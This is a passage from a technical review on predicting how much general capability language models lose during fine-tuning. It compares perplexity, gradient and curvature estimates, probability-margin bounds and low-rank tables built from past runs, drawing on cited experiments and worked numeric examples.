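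This study measures average change rather than capability loss. The starting models had no instruction training, so much of the change probably came from the models getting better at following instructions. A dataset could raise the average while lowering factual recall. The study also included no datasets of refusals.

The evidence for the relationship also comes from only ten datasets. With ten points for each model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and pooling the models doesn't add datasets. Three of the ten came from one collection, FLAN, which lowered scores on most benchmarks. Examples in FLAN's knowledge subset average 22 words, so models trained on it may have learned to give short answers, which would lower their scores on problems that need worked steps. If FLAN's short answers also have high perplexity, the format could explain both the perplexity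 and the poor scores.

Another of their findings fits the proposed mechanism poorly. Models whose middle layers changed more tended to improve more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if large updates were simply harmful. However, the average includes gains, so this may only mean that the models that learned the most also changed the most.

Developers also can't get an estimate in points from such a correlation, as the perplexity baseline's large errors in the *TuneAhead* experiments showed.

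### Same questions, different answers

Datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of perplexity. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) kept the questions fixed and changed only the answers. They used LoRA to train several instruction-tuned models on short Python problems or competition mathematics. In one condition, people had written the answers. In another, the model rephrased the human answers in its own style. In a third, the model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the researchers kept a correct one with low perplexity.

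In a fourth condition they used the human answers but masked the unlikely tokens. The model still reads a masked token, but the training program leaves it out of the loss. They masked the 20 to 24% of tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on Python problems were as follows, with changes as a percentage of the starting score:

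| Training answers | Average perplexity | Change on other tests | Change on Python test | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% | 17.75 |
| Rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% | 7.31 |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% | 6.53 |
| Human, unlikely tokens masked | | −0.2% | +3.2% | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning on the human answers lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 72.6% to 18.5%. The first three rows are in the order the likelihood view predicts, and the fourth suggests that a minority of tokens caused the damage.

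The size of the weight change seems to explain this in one model but not in Gemma 2 2B. There, training on the rephrased answers changed the weights by 5.78 and caused a 3.2% loss on other tests, while training on the human answers changed them by 5.69 and caused a 38.2% loss. The direction of the change must therefore matter too.

Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama on the unmasked human answers with weight decay and dropout, two techniques that restrain learning. One run changed the weights by 0.54, about as much as masking did, but still lost 11.2% on the other tests, while the masked run in that comparison gained 1.9%. Two other runs with these techniques changed the weights slightly more, by 0.71 and 0.75, but lost less, 3.5% and 9.2%. The comparison supports an effect of unlikely tokens, but the runs vary too much to measure it precisely.

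A further control on Gemma weakens the case. Masking the most unlikely quarter of tokens turned a 38.2% loss into a 0.4% gain. But masking a random quarter cut the loss to 8.6%, and masking the *most* likely quarter cut it to 7.9%. More than three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which tokens were masked, and perplexity can't explain that part. The unmasked run may have been unusually fragile. Training on the human answers without masking also didn't harm every model, since Gemma 2 9B gained 4.7% on the other tests.

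### Whether familiar data only teaches less

Familiar data might do less damage only because the model learns less from it. A model trained on answers it would have given anyway forgets little but also learns little, so a developer who chose the data with the lowest perplexity would barely be training the model. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to compare runs that learned the new task equally well.

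Most of the comparisons above don't do that. Harada and colleagues average the gains and losses together. In the main experiments of Wu and colleagues, training on human answers often made the model worse at the new task, so the unfamiliar data did more damage and taught less. This appears to contradict the objection, but a run that fails at its own task is a poor baseline, and the learning rate was probably too high for that data. When they reduced the rate 200-fold, Llama's decline on the other tests shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its Python score rose by 1.3%. Masking at the same low rate raised the scores by 1.4% on the other tests and 2.2% on Python.

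The restrained run that lost 11.2% comes closer to a fair test, because it nearly matched the masked run in both weight change and improvement on the Python problems (2.9% against 3.1%). However, both runs learned almost nothing. Their gains amount to six or seven extra correct answers out of 378, and another run, whose weight change rounded to zero, gained about five.

Prashant and colleagues provide a better test because they applied the same masking to tasks on which ordinary SFT produced large gains. Capability loss here is the average over four general tests, and the Galician gain is the increase in how often a judge model preferred the trained model's Galician to the starting model's, counting ties.

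| Model and new task | Gain, ordinary SFT | Gain, masked | Capability loss, ordinary SFT | Capability loss, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 17.5 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 47.0 | 45.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 39.0 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 33.3 | 20.0 | 10.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | 30.0 | 0.3 | 9.6 | −0.6 |
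| Llama-3-8B, invented authors | 30.5 | −2.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |

The objection fails in the first row, where Llama learned the chemistry about equally well with and without the unlikely tokens, and masking them removed almost all of the capability loss. The objection is right for the invented authors, because the unlikely tokens in that dataset include the facts the model is supposed to learn, such as a birthplace or a book title, and a model that skips them learns nothing. Likely tokens can also be harmful, since Llama lost 3.4 points in the last row without learning anything.

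The difference probably arises because some surprising tokens carry new content and others carry only someone else's style. A chemistry answer can be surprising because its author words the explanation differently from the model, even though the model doesn't need that wording to solve the problem. Perplexity combines both kinds of surprise, so it is a better warning of avoidable damage when the alignment data asks for behavior the model can already produce than when the data contains something new.

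### When likely text does more harm

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) found the opposite relationship in *Learning by Surprise*, a study of model collapse, the gradual decline of models that train repeatedly on generated text. They gave Llama 2 7B the first 64 tokens of each of 1,000 documents, let it continue each one for up to 64 more, fine-tuned it on the results, and repeated this for ten rounds. With documents from Wikipedia, news articles and scientific abstracts combined, the diversity of the model's words fell by about 7.5%. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage, fell by about 23% of its starting value. By the fifth round, it continued a passage about a Bulgarian church by repeating "The church is a" over and over. Fine-tuning on human text for ten rounds caused a much smaller decline.

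Gambetta and colleagues then used perplexity to choose training documents from a pool of human and generated text. Training on the least surprising documents made the collapse worse, while training on the most surprising ones slowed it and worked about as well as training on human text alone.

The sampling settings explain much of this. The temperature was 0.6, which favors words that are already likely, and the sampler chose only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. Suppose a model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and learns each round's text perfectly. After one round the probabilities are 0.76, 0.24 and 0. After two they are 0.87, 0.13 and 0, and after three the first word has a probability of 1. Every round's text has low perplexity, yet every round moves the model further toward the words it already favors. Choosing the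 least surprising documents strengthens this effect, while choosing surprising ones counteracts it and probably also brings in more of the human documents.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model's self-written answers were also more predictable than ordinary samples, but the model trained on them in a single run, after the researchers had removed the incorrect ones. Checking against correct answers adds information from outside the model, which the collapse experiment lacked. The outcomes also differ, because Wu and colleagues mostly measured accuracy, which can stay stable while variety declines. When they measured variety, the overlap between four answers to the same question rose from roughly 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale after training on human answers, with or without masking.

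Low perplexity is therefore reassuring when a developer plans one round of training on checked answers, but much less so when the model will go through several rounds on its own output.

### New facts and spillover

Since average perplexity does not separate new content from unfamiliar style, some researchers have directly measured whether the content is new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a PaLM 2 model could already answer them. They sampled its answers repeatedly under different prompts and labeled a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts.

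The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Its mistakes on other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early prevented most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. The share of unknown facts is therefore a useful warning only when combined with the number of passes through the data.

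Their results are also evidence against simply choosing the most familiar data. Training only on facts the model always answered correctly did not give the best overall accuracy. Facts it answered correctly only some of the time were more useful, perhaps because they taught it to retrieve knowledge it held less securely.

*How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025) narrows the measurement to a single word. The researchers wrote 1,320 short texts, each with a keyword in an odd context, trained models on them, and measured how much more likely the keyword became in unrelated contexts. For instance, a model trained on a story that connects the color vermilion with joy might then call sand vermilion. The less likely the keyword was before training, the more it spread, with a threshold at a probability of roughly one in a thousand. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and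 Llama models.

This is a real forecast, since anyone can compute the keyword's probability before training. But it predicts a particular kind of error, not a loss in test scores. Someone also has to pick out the keyword, which is easy in a text written around one odd word but much harder in a set of ordinary conversations.

### How familiar the old material is

The perplexity of alignment data is one number for the whole dataset, so it can't show whether mathematics or factual recall is more at risk, but the likelihood of the old material can differ from one ability to another. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this likelihood predicts what a model forgets in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured the change in loss on 50,000 examples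 from its earlier instruction training.

The model forgot more of the examples that had been unlikely under the pretrained model, before any instruction training. Among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had similar losses before the chemistry training, it forgot the likely ones about a quarter as much as the unlikely ones, so the pattern isn't just due to the model starting out worse at the unlikely ones. The pattern also held within individual sources of instruction data, so differences between subjects don't account for it.

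The experiment used only one new dataset, so it can't show whether familiarity would help rank several datasets. It also measures forgetting by loss rather than test scores. Still, it suggests that a developer should worry most about abilities the model acquired late, from data unlike its pretraining text.

Feng and colleagues also found direct evidence that the order of learning matters. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models with different amounts of music-related text mixed in, then trained them all on that text until they stopped improving and had nearly the same loss on it. But after further training on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text during pretraining retained it better. A forecaster who measured only the models' likelihoods on the music text before the chemistry training would have seen almost no difference between them. Detecting the risk can therefore require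 the pretrained model from before instruction tuning, which developers don't always release.

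## The view that gradients show which capabilities will suffer

Unlike a dataset's perplexity, gradients can in principle show which ability is at risk. Mathematics and programming problems have different gradients, and a developer can compare each with the gradient on the alignment data before training starts. Because gradients depend on answers as well as prompts, they can also reveal a conflict when the alignment data contains a refusal of a question from a programming test. Comparing only the prompts would miss this conflict.

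### The one-step estimate

The influence estimate is the first term of a Taylor expansion. Let g_cap be the gradient of the loss on text that exercises an old ability, and g_data the gradient on a batch of alignment data. With the second term included, one plain training step at learning rate η changes the loss on the old text by about

−η g_cap · g_data + ½ η² g_dataᵀ H g_data.

The first term treats the loss as a straight slope. The second term corrects for curvature using the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the loss on the old text, which measures how fast g_cap changes as the weights move. Both terms describe the loss, not a test score.

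There is some evidence that the first term picks out the right questions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took test questions whose gradients conflicted with the training gradients and ranked them by how strongly they conflicted. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the third with the strongest conflict contained 137 forgotten MMLU questions, while the third with the weakest contained 4. The gap was smaller on medical exam questions, with 113 forgotten in the strongest third and 37 in the weakest. A developer could use such a ranking as a forecast only if the gradients came from the starting model, because gradients change during training.

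Several better-known methods build on the same product. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. The model weights that minimize the training loss would shift by −H_train⁻¹ g_data per unit of extra weight on the example, where H_train is the Hessian of the training loss. The loss on the old text would therefore change by about −g_cap · H_train⁻¹ g_data, which is the first term with the plain gradient step replaced by the shift in the minimum. Gradient tracing, from Pruthi and colleagues (2020), adds up η g_cap · g_data over the steps of a run, using saved copies of the model. This follows the actual training more closely, but it applies to a finished run and does not forecast a new one.

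Tangent kernels separate the product into parts. Suppose a model has a single output f and trains on squared error, ½(f − y)². Its gradient on an example is the error, f − y, times the gradient of the output, so

g_cap · g_data = (error on old example) × (error on new example) × (∇f_old · ∇f_new).

The last factor, the tangent kernel, measures how much a change in one output also changes the other, whether or not that change is harmful. Doan and colleagues (2021) used the overlap between the kernels of different tasks to explain forgetting. A large overlap means the new training will affect the old task, but the size of the effect also depends on how much the model still has to learn.

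### When curvature outweighs the slope

The influence estimate can even get the direction of the change wrong. For example, a model might have two weights, with g_data = (1, 0), g_cap = (0.01, 0), and an H with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first term is −0.1 × 0.01 = −0.001, which is a small improvement. The second term is ½ × 0.1² × 4 = 0.02. The loss on the old text therefore rises by 0.019, even though the two gradients point in the same direction.

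A lower learning rate makes the estimate right for one step but not for a whole run. At a rate of 0.001, the first step lowers the loss as the influence estimate predicts. If training continues in the same direction, the improvement is gone after five steps, because the first term grows with the distance moved and the second with its square. After 100 steps, the weights have moved as far as they did in the single large step, and the loss has again risen by 0.019. A developer who measured g_cap only at the start would miss the problem, but one who recomputed it during training would see its product with g_data turn negative after three steps.

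This failure is likely when the model has already mastered the old ability. At a minimum of the loss on the old text, g_cap is zero, so the influence estimate is zero for every dataset, but any movement in a curved direction raises the loss. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this argument for language models. The earlier two-weight regression example is an extreme case. After training on task 1, the model had no error on it, so the first term was zero at every angle between the tasks. Forgetting still reached 0.25 at 45°, all from the second term.

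Real starting models are probably not at a minimum for every ability, though. Pretraining pushes the average gradient over all its text toward zero, but the gradients for individual subjects can cancel out in that average without being zero themselves. A model that answers 70% of mathematics problems correctly can still improve. The influence estimate should therefore work best for partly learned abilities and worst for thoroughly learned ones, which are often those a developer most wants to protect.

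The full Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has 49 billion billion entries, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* calls estimating or storing it infeasible for large language models. The one-step formula needs only the product H g_data. A developer can compute g_cap, move the weights slightly along g_data, compute g_cap again, and get the product from the difference. This takes about one extra gradient computation, but it only measures curvature in the direction of the first step. Over a longer run, the second-order formula can also become inaccurate, since fine-tuning may move the weights so far that higher-order terms dominate, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* warns.

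The formula also assumes that the weights move along the gradient, which isn't true of Adam or AdamW, because both divide out the size of each weight's gradient. Suppose g_data = (1, 0.001) and g_cap = (0.01, −1). Their dot product is 0.009, so a plain gradient step should slightly lower the loss on the old text. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, as if g_data were (1, 1). The dot product is then −0.99, so the estimated change becomes a rise in the loss, about 110 times as large as the fall estimated for the plain step.

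Something like this seems to happen in language models. When a word never appears in the fine-tuning data, each step still produces a tiny gradient that lowers the word's probability, and Adam turns these gradients into much larger updates. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of such words, the lists of numbers the model uses to score each possible next token. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, ε, so raising ε for these embeddings keeps their updates small. This removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with no loss of learning on the new task. A forecaster should therefore multiply g_cap by the update the optimizer would make rather than by the raw gradient.

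### Predicting which facts survive

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far into a real training run local estimates hold. In their main setup, they taught a model 320 invented facts, each a question with four possible answers, and chose 64 of them to protect. They then trained the model on 128 new facts of the same kind for 40 steps and checked whether it still knew the protected ones. In another version, the protected facts were true ones that the model already knew, and the new data consisted of false statements about other subjects. They used LoRA and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step follows the gradient of a small batch, and they capped the gradient's length.

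For each protected fact, they tracked a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the strongest wrong answer 0.3, the margin is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero.

To measure how the margins respond to training, they used gradients to find eight directions in which small changes to the weights strongly affect the margins. They made one complete reference run, then repeated it many times with the same batches, each time nudging the weights along one direction at a chosen step and recording the later change in every margin. These probes let them predict the effect of any small combination of nudges. Across six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. With random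 directions, the correlation was only 0.057.

The probes nevertheless did not predict forgetting. Su and Zhang preregistered five predictions, writing down what would count as success before running the tests, and all five failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Each fact's probability of being forgotten, with an average error of at most 0.05 | Average error of 0.060, all from false alarms |
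| Rotating the noise added to training changes the rate of forgetting by 0.145 | A change of 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.105 |
| Facts whose responses change most during the run have the largest prediction errors | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
| Two runs that reach identical margins have the same range of possible futures | The futures differed (p = 0.00035) |
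| Gradients of the protected facts predict how such runs diverge | They predicted how far, but not in which direction |

The first prediction failed by only a small margin. The fourth failure is more serious for forecasting, because even knowing exactly how well a model has learned each fact would not be enough to determine what it will forget next.

Much of the trouble comes from how far training moves the weights. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked the probes' predictions for weight changes of up to 0.08. Forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as far. The randomness of an ordinary 40-step run alone moves the weights by about 0.77, so every run leaves the tested region. They also proved that local measurements cannot solve this in general, because two systems can behave identically inside the tested region and have very different probabilities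 of forgetting once training leaves it.

They had more success with a less ambitious question. Instead of predicting the path of each margin, they bounded the probability that a different order of batches would push it to zero. Let a be the lowest margin during the reference run, minus a small buffer of 0.01. Let R be the most that changes in a fact's measured responses during the run could add to the movement of its margin. If R is smaller than a, then under the linear model from the probes

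probability of forgetting ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) ),

where V is an estimate of the variance of the margin's random movement and c is the most that one step can move it. Take a = 0.5, V = 0.01 and c = 0.02. If R is 0, the bound is about 1 in 12,000. If R is 0.3, it rises to 17%, and if R is 0.5 or more there is no bound at all.

They tested this in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, type of data, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 further runs per condition. A simplified version of the bound, which sets R to zero, gave a forgetting probability below 5% for 81% of the facts that survived the reference run. But in 14 conditions, the model forgot some facts significantly more often than the simplified bound allowed. R was at least as large as a for all 34 of those facts. The complete bound held in every condition. Across 34,256 combinations of a fact and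 a test run, the model never forgot a fact to which the complete bound gave a forgetting probability below 5%.

Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after looking at some of the results, so they preregistered two more tests with 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified version failed on only three facts, so there is less evidence about where it fails than one might expect from 43 conditions.

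The complete bound covers only 24% of the facts that survived the reference run. Most of the others survived too, so a fact's lack of coverage doesn't mean it is likely to be forgotten. The method also requires a training run, plus probes that take as much compute as another 38 runs at 40 steps or 68 at 80 steps. Simply repeating the training 59 times without forgetting a fact would support the same 5% limit with 95% confidence. The method makes sense for an update that many users will repeat from the same model, but not for deciding whether to do a single run. It also depends on SGD, because under Adam the margins stopped responding in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

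The results also suggest a limit on any forecast based on data alone. At one learning rate, a different random seed alone raised the number of forgetting events in the smallest Qwen3 model from 0 to 233. The seed affected both the earlier training on the protected facts and the order of the later batches, so someone who looked only at the new data would not see these differences.

### Damage that begins late

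Another argument for considering curvature comes from research on the reverse problem, where later fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can happen even when the new data's gradient is at right angles to every direction that matters for safety. The influence estimate is then zero, but the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and training can curve into a direction that affects safety.

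For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y. Safety depends only on y, and moving y away from zero raises the safety loss by ½y². The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and training starts at (0, 0). The first step changes only x, so it doesn't affect safety. But as x grows, the gradient begins to change y as well. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ½t², so the safety loss has risen by about t⁴/8. That rise is 0.0002 at t = 0.2 and 0.0032 at t = 0.4, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

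If damage grew with the fourth power of training time, it would be very hard to predict. A tenth of the way through a run, the model would have only one ten-thousandth of the final damage, and both the starting gradients and a short trial run would suggest little risk.

Springer and colleagues try to prove that this growth rate holds generally under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first update nearly avoids them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends training toward them. But their lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³. Since t³ is 100 times t⁴ at t = 0.01, this term can cancel the predicted damage early in training, which is when the result should apply. The proof therefore doesn't establish fourth-power growth as a general law, though the example shows that it is possible.

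The mathematics would apply to arithmetic as well as to refusals, because the paper defines a skill as giving high probability to a chosen set of answers. The assumptions transfer less well, because the proof requires the starting model to match the ideal answers exactly, which no model does on a hard mathematics test. The paper offers a weaker assumption, but it still assumes that no small change to the weights would improve the skill at a steady rate. This matters because alignment training sometimes improves mathematics. Capabilities may also depend on many more directions than safety does. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety but left its capabilities intact.

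Their experiments measured harmfulness rather than capability. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and used a judge model to rate the answers to dangerous requests from 1 to 5. To explain the differences, they computed an overlap score for how far the weights moved in directions that were sharply curved for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that made the models more dangerous from the benign ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Like drift, the score can't serve as a forecast because it requires the finished model. Springer and colleagues suggest estimating the bending effect beforehand, but they say the necessary curvature calculation would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

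Forecasts that ignore the starting model may be unreliable. Full fine-tuning on 100 random grade-school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Qwen was trained at twice the learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

### Removing the conflicting part of each update

If gradient conflict causes capability loss, removing the conflict should prevent it. Sun and colleagues tested this during safety training. They computed gradients on general examples, typically 100 to 200 for each ability, and subtracted the part along those gradients from each safety update. For example, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only reference gradient points along (1, 0), the model trains on (0, 4). The loss on the reference examples then stays the same to first order.

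Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Direct Preference Optimization show that the choice of reference gradients matters. SimpleQA tests short factual questions, and HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Training | SimpleQA (%) | HHH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.33 | 88.77 |
| Ordinary safety training | 1.57 | 87.52 |
| Protecting helpfulness only | 1.94 | 88.74 |
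| Protecting truthfulness only | 3.17 | 87.54 |
| Protecting both, gradients updated every 5 steps | 3.35 | 90.68 |
| Protecting both, gradients from the start only | 1.50 | 88.98 |

Protecting truthfulness restored most of the lost factual recall and did almost nothing for HHH, while protecting helpfulness had roughly the opposite effect. This is the best evidence for the gradient view because it suggests that an ability's gradient contains information specific to that ability. However, the differences are small, and the SimpleQA scores are so low that a loss is hard to measure.

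The last row is evidence against using gradients to forecast capability loss. Only the starting gradients are available before training, and with those the method did not protect SimpleQA. Updating the gradients every ten steps protected it less than updating them every five, with a score of 2.91%. These results are expected if conflicts appear during training, as in the two-weight example where g_cap changed sign. The starting gradients were still useful for MMLU, which ended at 74.93%, above the starting model's 73.50%.

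Weaker safety training may partly explain why projection preserves abilities, but it can't be the whole explanation. On StrongReject, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the score after supervised fine-tuning was 87.37 with projection and 90.48 without. After preference training, however, the score was higher with projection, at 72.64 against 63.60. Projection also failed to protect some abilities. On AdvGLUE, a test of robustness to misleading wording, supervised safety training lowered the score from 77.55 to 69.48, and with projection it was still only 69.72. Neither set of reference examples was about that ability.

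### How close each answer is to changing

Gradients describe how training pushes the model, but whether a push changes an answer also depends on how secure the answer was before training. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers a theory that includes a measure of this security.

According to the theory, a model represents more features, such as topics or grammatical roles, than it has dimensions. This is possible because features rarely occur together, so their directions can overlap slightly without much confusion. Narrow fine-tuning data makes certain features occur together constantly, and training merges their directions to save space. When one of those features later appears alone in an ordinary question, it partly activates the others. This moves the model's internal state toward words associated with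 them, and if it moves far enough, a wrong word becomes more likely than the right one.

A developer can compute the distance to that point before training. For a correct token j and a competitor k, the normalized margin is

(score of j − score of k) / (‖W_j − W_k‖ × ‖h‖),

where h is the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token scores, and W_j and W_k are the output embeddings of the two tokens. Suppose the scores are 12 and 9, the embeddings are 2 apart and h has length 10. The margin is 3 / (2 × 10) = 0.15, so a movement of 15% of the length of h, in the worst direction, would be enough to change which token scores higher.

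Chen and colleagues used these margins to design a training penalty rather than to predict capability loss. During fine-tuning, the penalty discourages large changes in the margins on a set of general examples. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems mixed with general examples, the penalty reduced the number of times a competing token newly overtook the correct one from 2.32 million to 1.55 million, counting many competitors at each position. Average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks was 68.3% with the penalty and 66.8% without it. The gain was only 1.5 points even though these reversals fell by a third, perhaps because most of them involved tokens that the model would never have chosen.

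The theory also suggests that gradient projection will eventually leave no directions free for training, because the protected directions could fill the whole space. This is a problem for methods that protect directions in a layer's internal state, which has only a few thousand dimensions. It is less of a problem for Sun and colleagues, who protected two directions in a space of billions of weights.

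There is evidence that the margin helps rank answers by risk. In five of the six conditions where Su and Zhang made the comparison, the margin from the reference run ranked facts by their risk of being forgotten better than the simplified bound did. But the starting model's margins are the same whichever alignment dataset the developer plans to use, so they can identify fragile answers without showing which dataset would break them. Comparing datasets also requires an estimate of the push, and gradients from the starting model have not reliably provided one over a full run.

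## The view that past runs and short trials predict best

Distance, perplexity and gradients each capture only part of what fine-tuning does to a model, and each predicts poorly when the other parts matter. A developer can instead fit a statistical predictor to the outcomes of many earlier fine-tuning runs, without assuming what causes capability loss. The predictor can use any measurement that helps, including perplexity, with weights fitted to the past outcomes. Supporters of this view often add a short trial run, because even a hundred steps of real training reflect the combined effect of the model, the data and the training settings.

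### A table of tasks and forgotten examples

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, looked for patterns in records of forgetting. They fine-tuned the same model separately on many tasks and, after each run, measured how much its loss had risen on each of a large set of old examples. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each old example. For OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public, the table covered 85 tasks, including translation, summarization and question answering, and 141,876 passages of pretraining text.

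Such a table could be hopelessly complicated, with every task damaging its own peculiar set of examples. In the simplest possible table, each task has one number for how strongly it disturbs the model, each old example has one number for how fragile it is, and the forgetting is the product of the two. A table like this has rank one. Here is an invented case:

| Task | Example A (fragility 0.1) | Example B (fragility 0.3) | Example C (fragility 0.4) |
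|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (strength 1) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Summarization (strength 2) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| New task (strength unknown) | 0.15 | ? | ? |

One measured entry is enough to complete the last row. The new task raised the loss on A by 0.15, so its strength is 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5, and the forecasts are 0.45 for B and 0.60 for C. Any measurement error affects the whole row, so if the developer had measured 0.18 for A, the other two forecasts would also be 20% higher. The forecast would also fail if the new task contradicted something in C, because a rank-one table cannot represent a relationship specific to one task and one example. Adding a second product, with its own set of task and example numbers, makes the table rank two and allows for some of these relationships.

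The real tables were fairly simple. Rank-one approximations explained more than half of the variation in forgetting in the OLMo models, and rank-three approximations at least 69%. The fragility numbers may partly reflect how familiar each example was from pretraining, since Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 2 forgot familiar examples less.

The pattern was weaker in newer models. In a comparison on 19 tasks, a rank-three approximation of the table explained more than 88% of the variation in the Pythia and MPT models, but about 75% in OLMo-7B and 65% in OLMo 2. Jin and Ren suggest that models with broader knowledge forget in more complicated ways. They found some support for this in small image classifiers, where a rank-one approximation explained over 80% of the variation when the new tasks were unlike the original training, but only about 50% when they overlapped with it. If they are right,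 the tables for today's much more capable models could be harder to complete.

Jin and Ren also compared past forgetting with the predictors from the other views. In OLMo-7B, the similarity between a task and an old example, measured with an OpenAI embedding model, correlated with forgetting at 0.165. The correlation was 0.013 for the product of their gradients and −0.004 for the product of the old example's gradient and the actual change in the weights. The forgetting caused by one task correlated with the forgetting caused by another at 0.40 on average. This is strong evidence for using past runs, although Jin and Ren compressed the gradients with random projections to save storage, which may have weakened the gradient methods.

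### Filling in the table for a new task

To predict forgetting for a new task, Jin and Ren fine-tune the model on it and measure the forgetting on 30 randomly chosen old examples, which takes a few seconds. They then estimate the forgetting on the other old examples from these 30 measurements and the full results for earlier tasks. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how someone would rate thousands of films from a few of that person's ratings and many ratings by other people.

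They compared three ways of doing this. The additive method assigns a number to each task and each old example, then adds the two numbers to predict forgetting. The nearest-neighbor method bases its prediction on the forgetting caused by past tasks with similar results on the 30 measured examples. Matrix factorization uses the same kind of calculation as the invented table above, but with five products instead of one. As a baseline, they trained an embedding model to predict forgetting from the text of the task and the old example. The root-mean-square errors below have no stated unit, so they are useful only for comparing methods.

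| Method | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | MPT-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-Instruct, unfamiliar kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.81 | 7.40 | 13.33 | 15.57 | 38.90 |
| Nearest neighbor | 2.79 | 7.33 | 12.80 | 14.30 | 38.77 |
| Matrix factorization | 2.80 | 7.14 | 10.41 | 13.74 | 40.47 |
| Text embeddings | 2.81 | 7.44 | 13.86 | 13.94 | 41.22 |

Matrix factorization's error was 22% lower than the additive method's on MPT-7B, but only 3.5% lower on OLMo-7B and barely lower on OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, then, a forecaster can predict almost as well using only how harmful each task is overall and how fragile each example is.

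The harder problem for forecasting is that the 30 measurements come from a model that has already trained on the new task. In the rank-one example, a developer choosing between datasets wants to know the strength of the new task, but the method measures it only after training. The method does predict which old examples the model will do worse on. This is useful, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to train.

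The embedding baseline is closer to a real forecast because it needs only the text and the records of past runs. Its error was slightly higher than matrix factorization's, by 4% on OLMo-7B and 1% on OLMo-7B-Instruct. So past runs may be nearly as useful when a developer has no measurements from the new run, at least for familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar kinds, every method's error was roughly two and a half to three times as large for OLMo-7B-Instruct, but errors were smaller for OLMo-7B and MPT-7B. These differences could partly reflect how much forgetting the tasks caused.

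### Replaying the examples most at risk

Jin and Ren used their predictions to decide which old examples to mix back into training, a technique called replay. Replay works well in general, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. But a developer can replay only a tiny part of an enormous pretraining dataset, so it might help to pick the examples most at risk of being forgotten.

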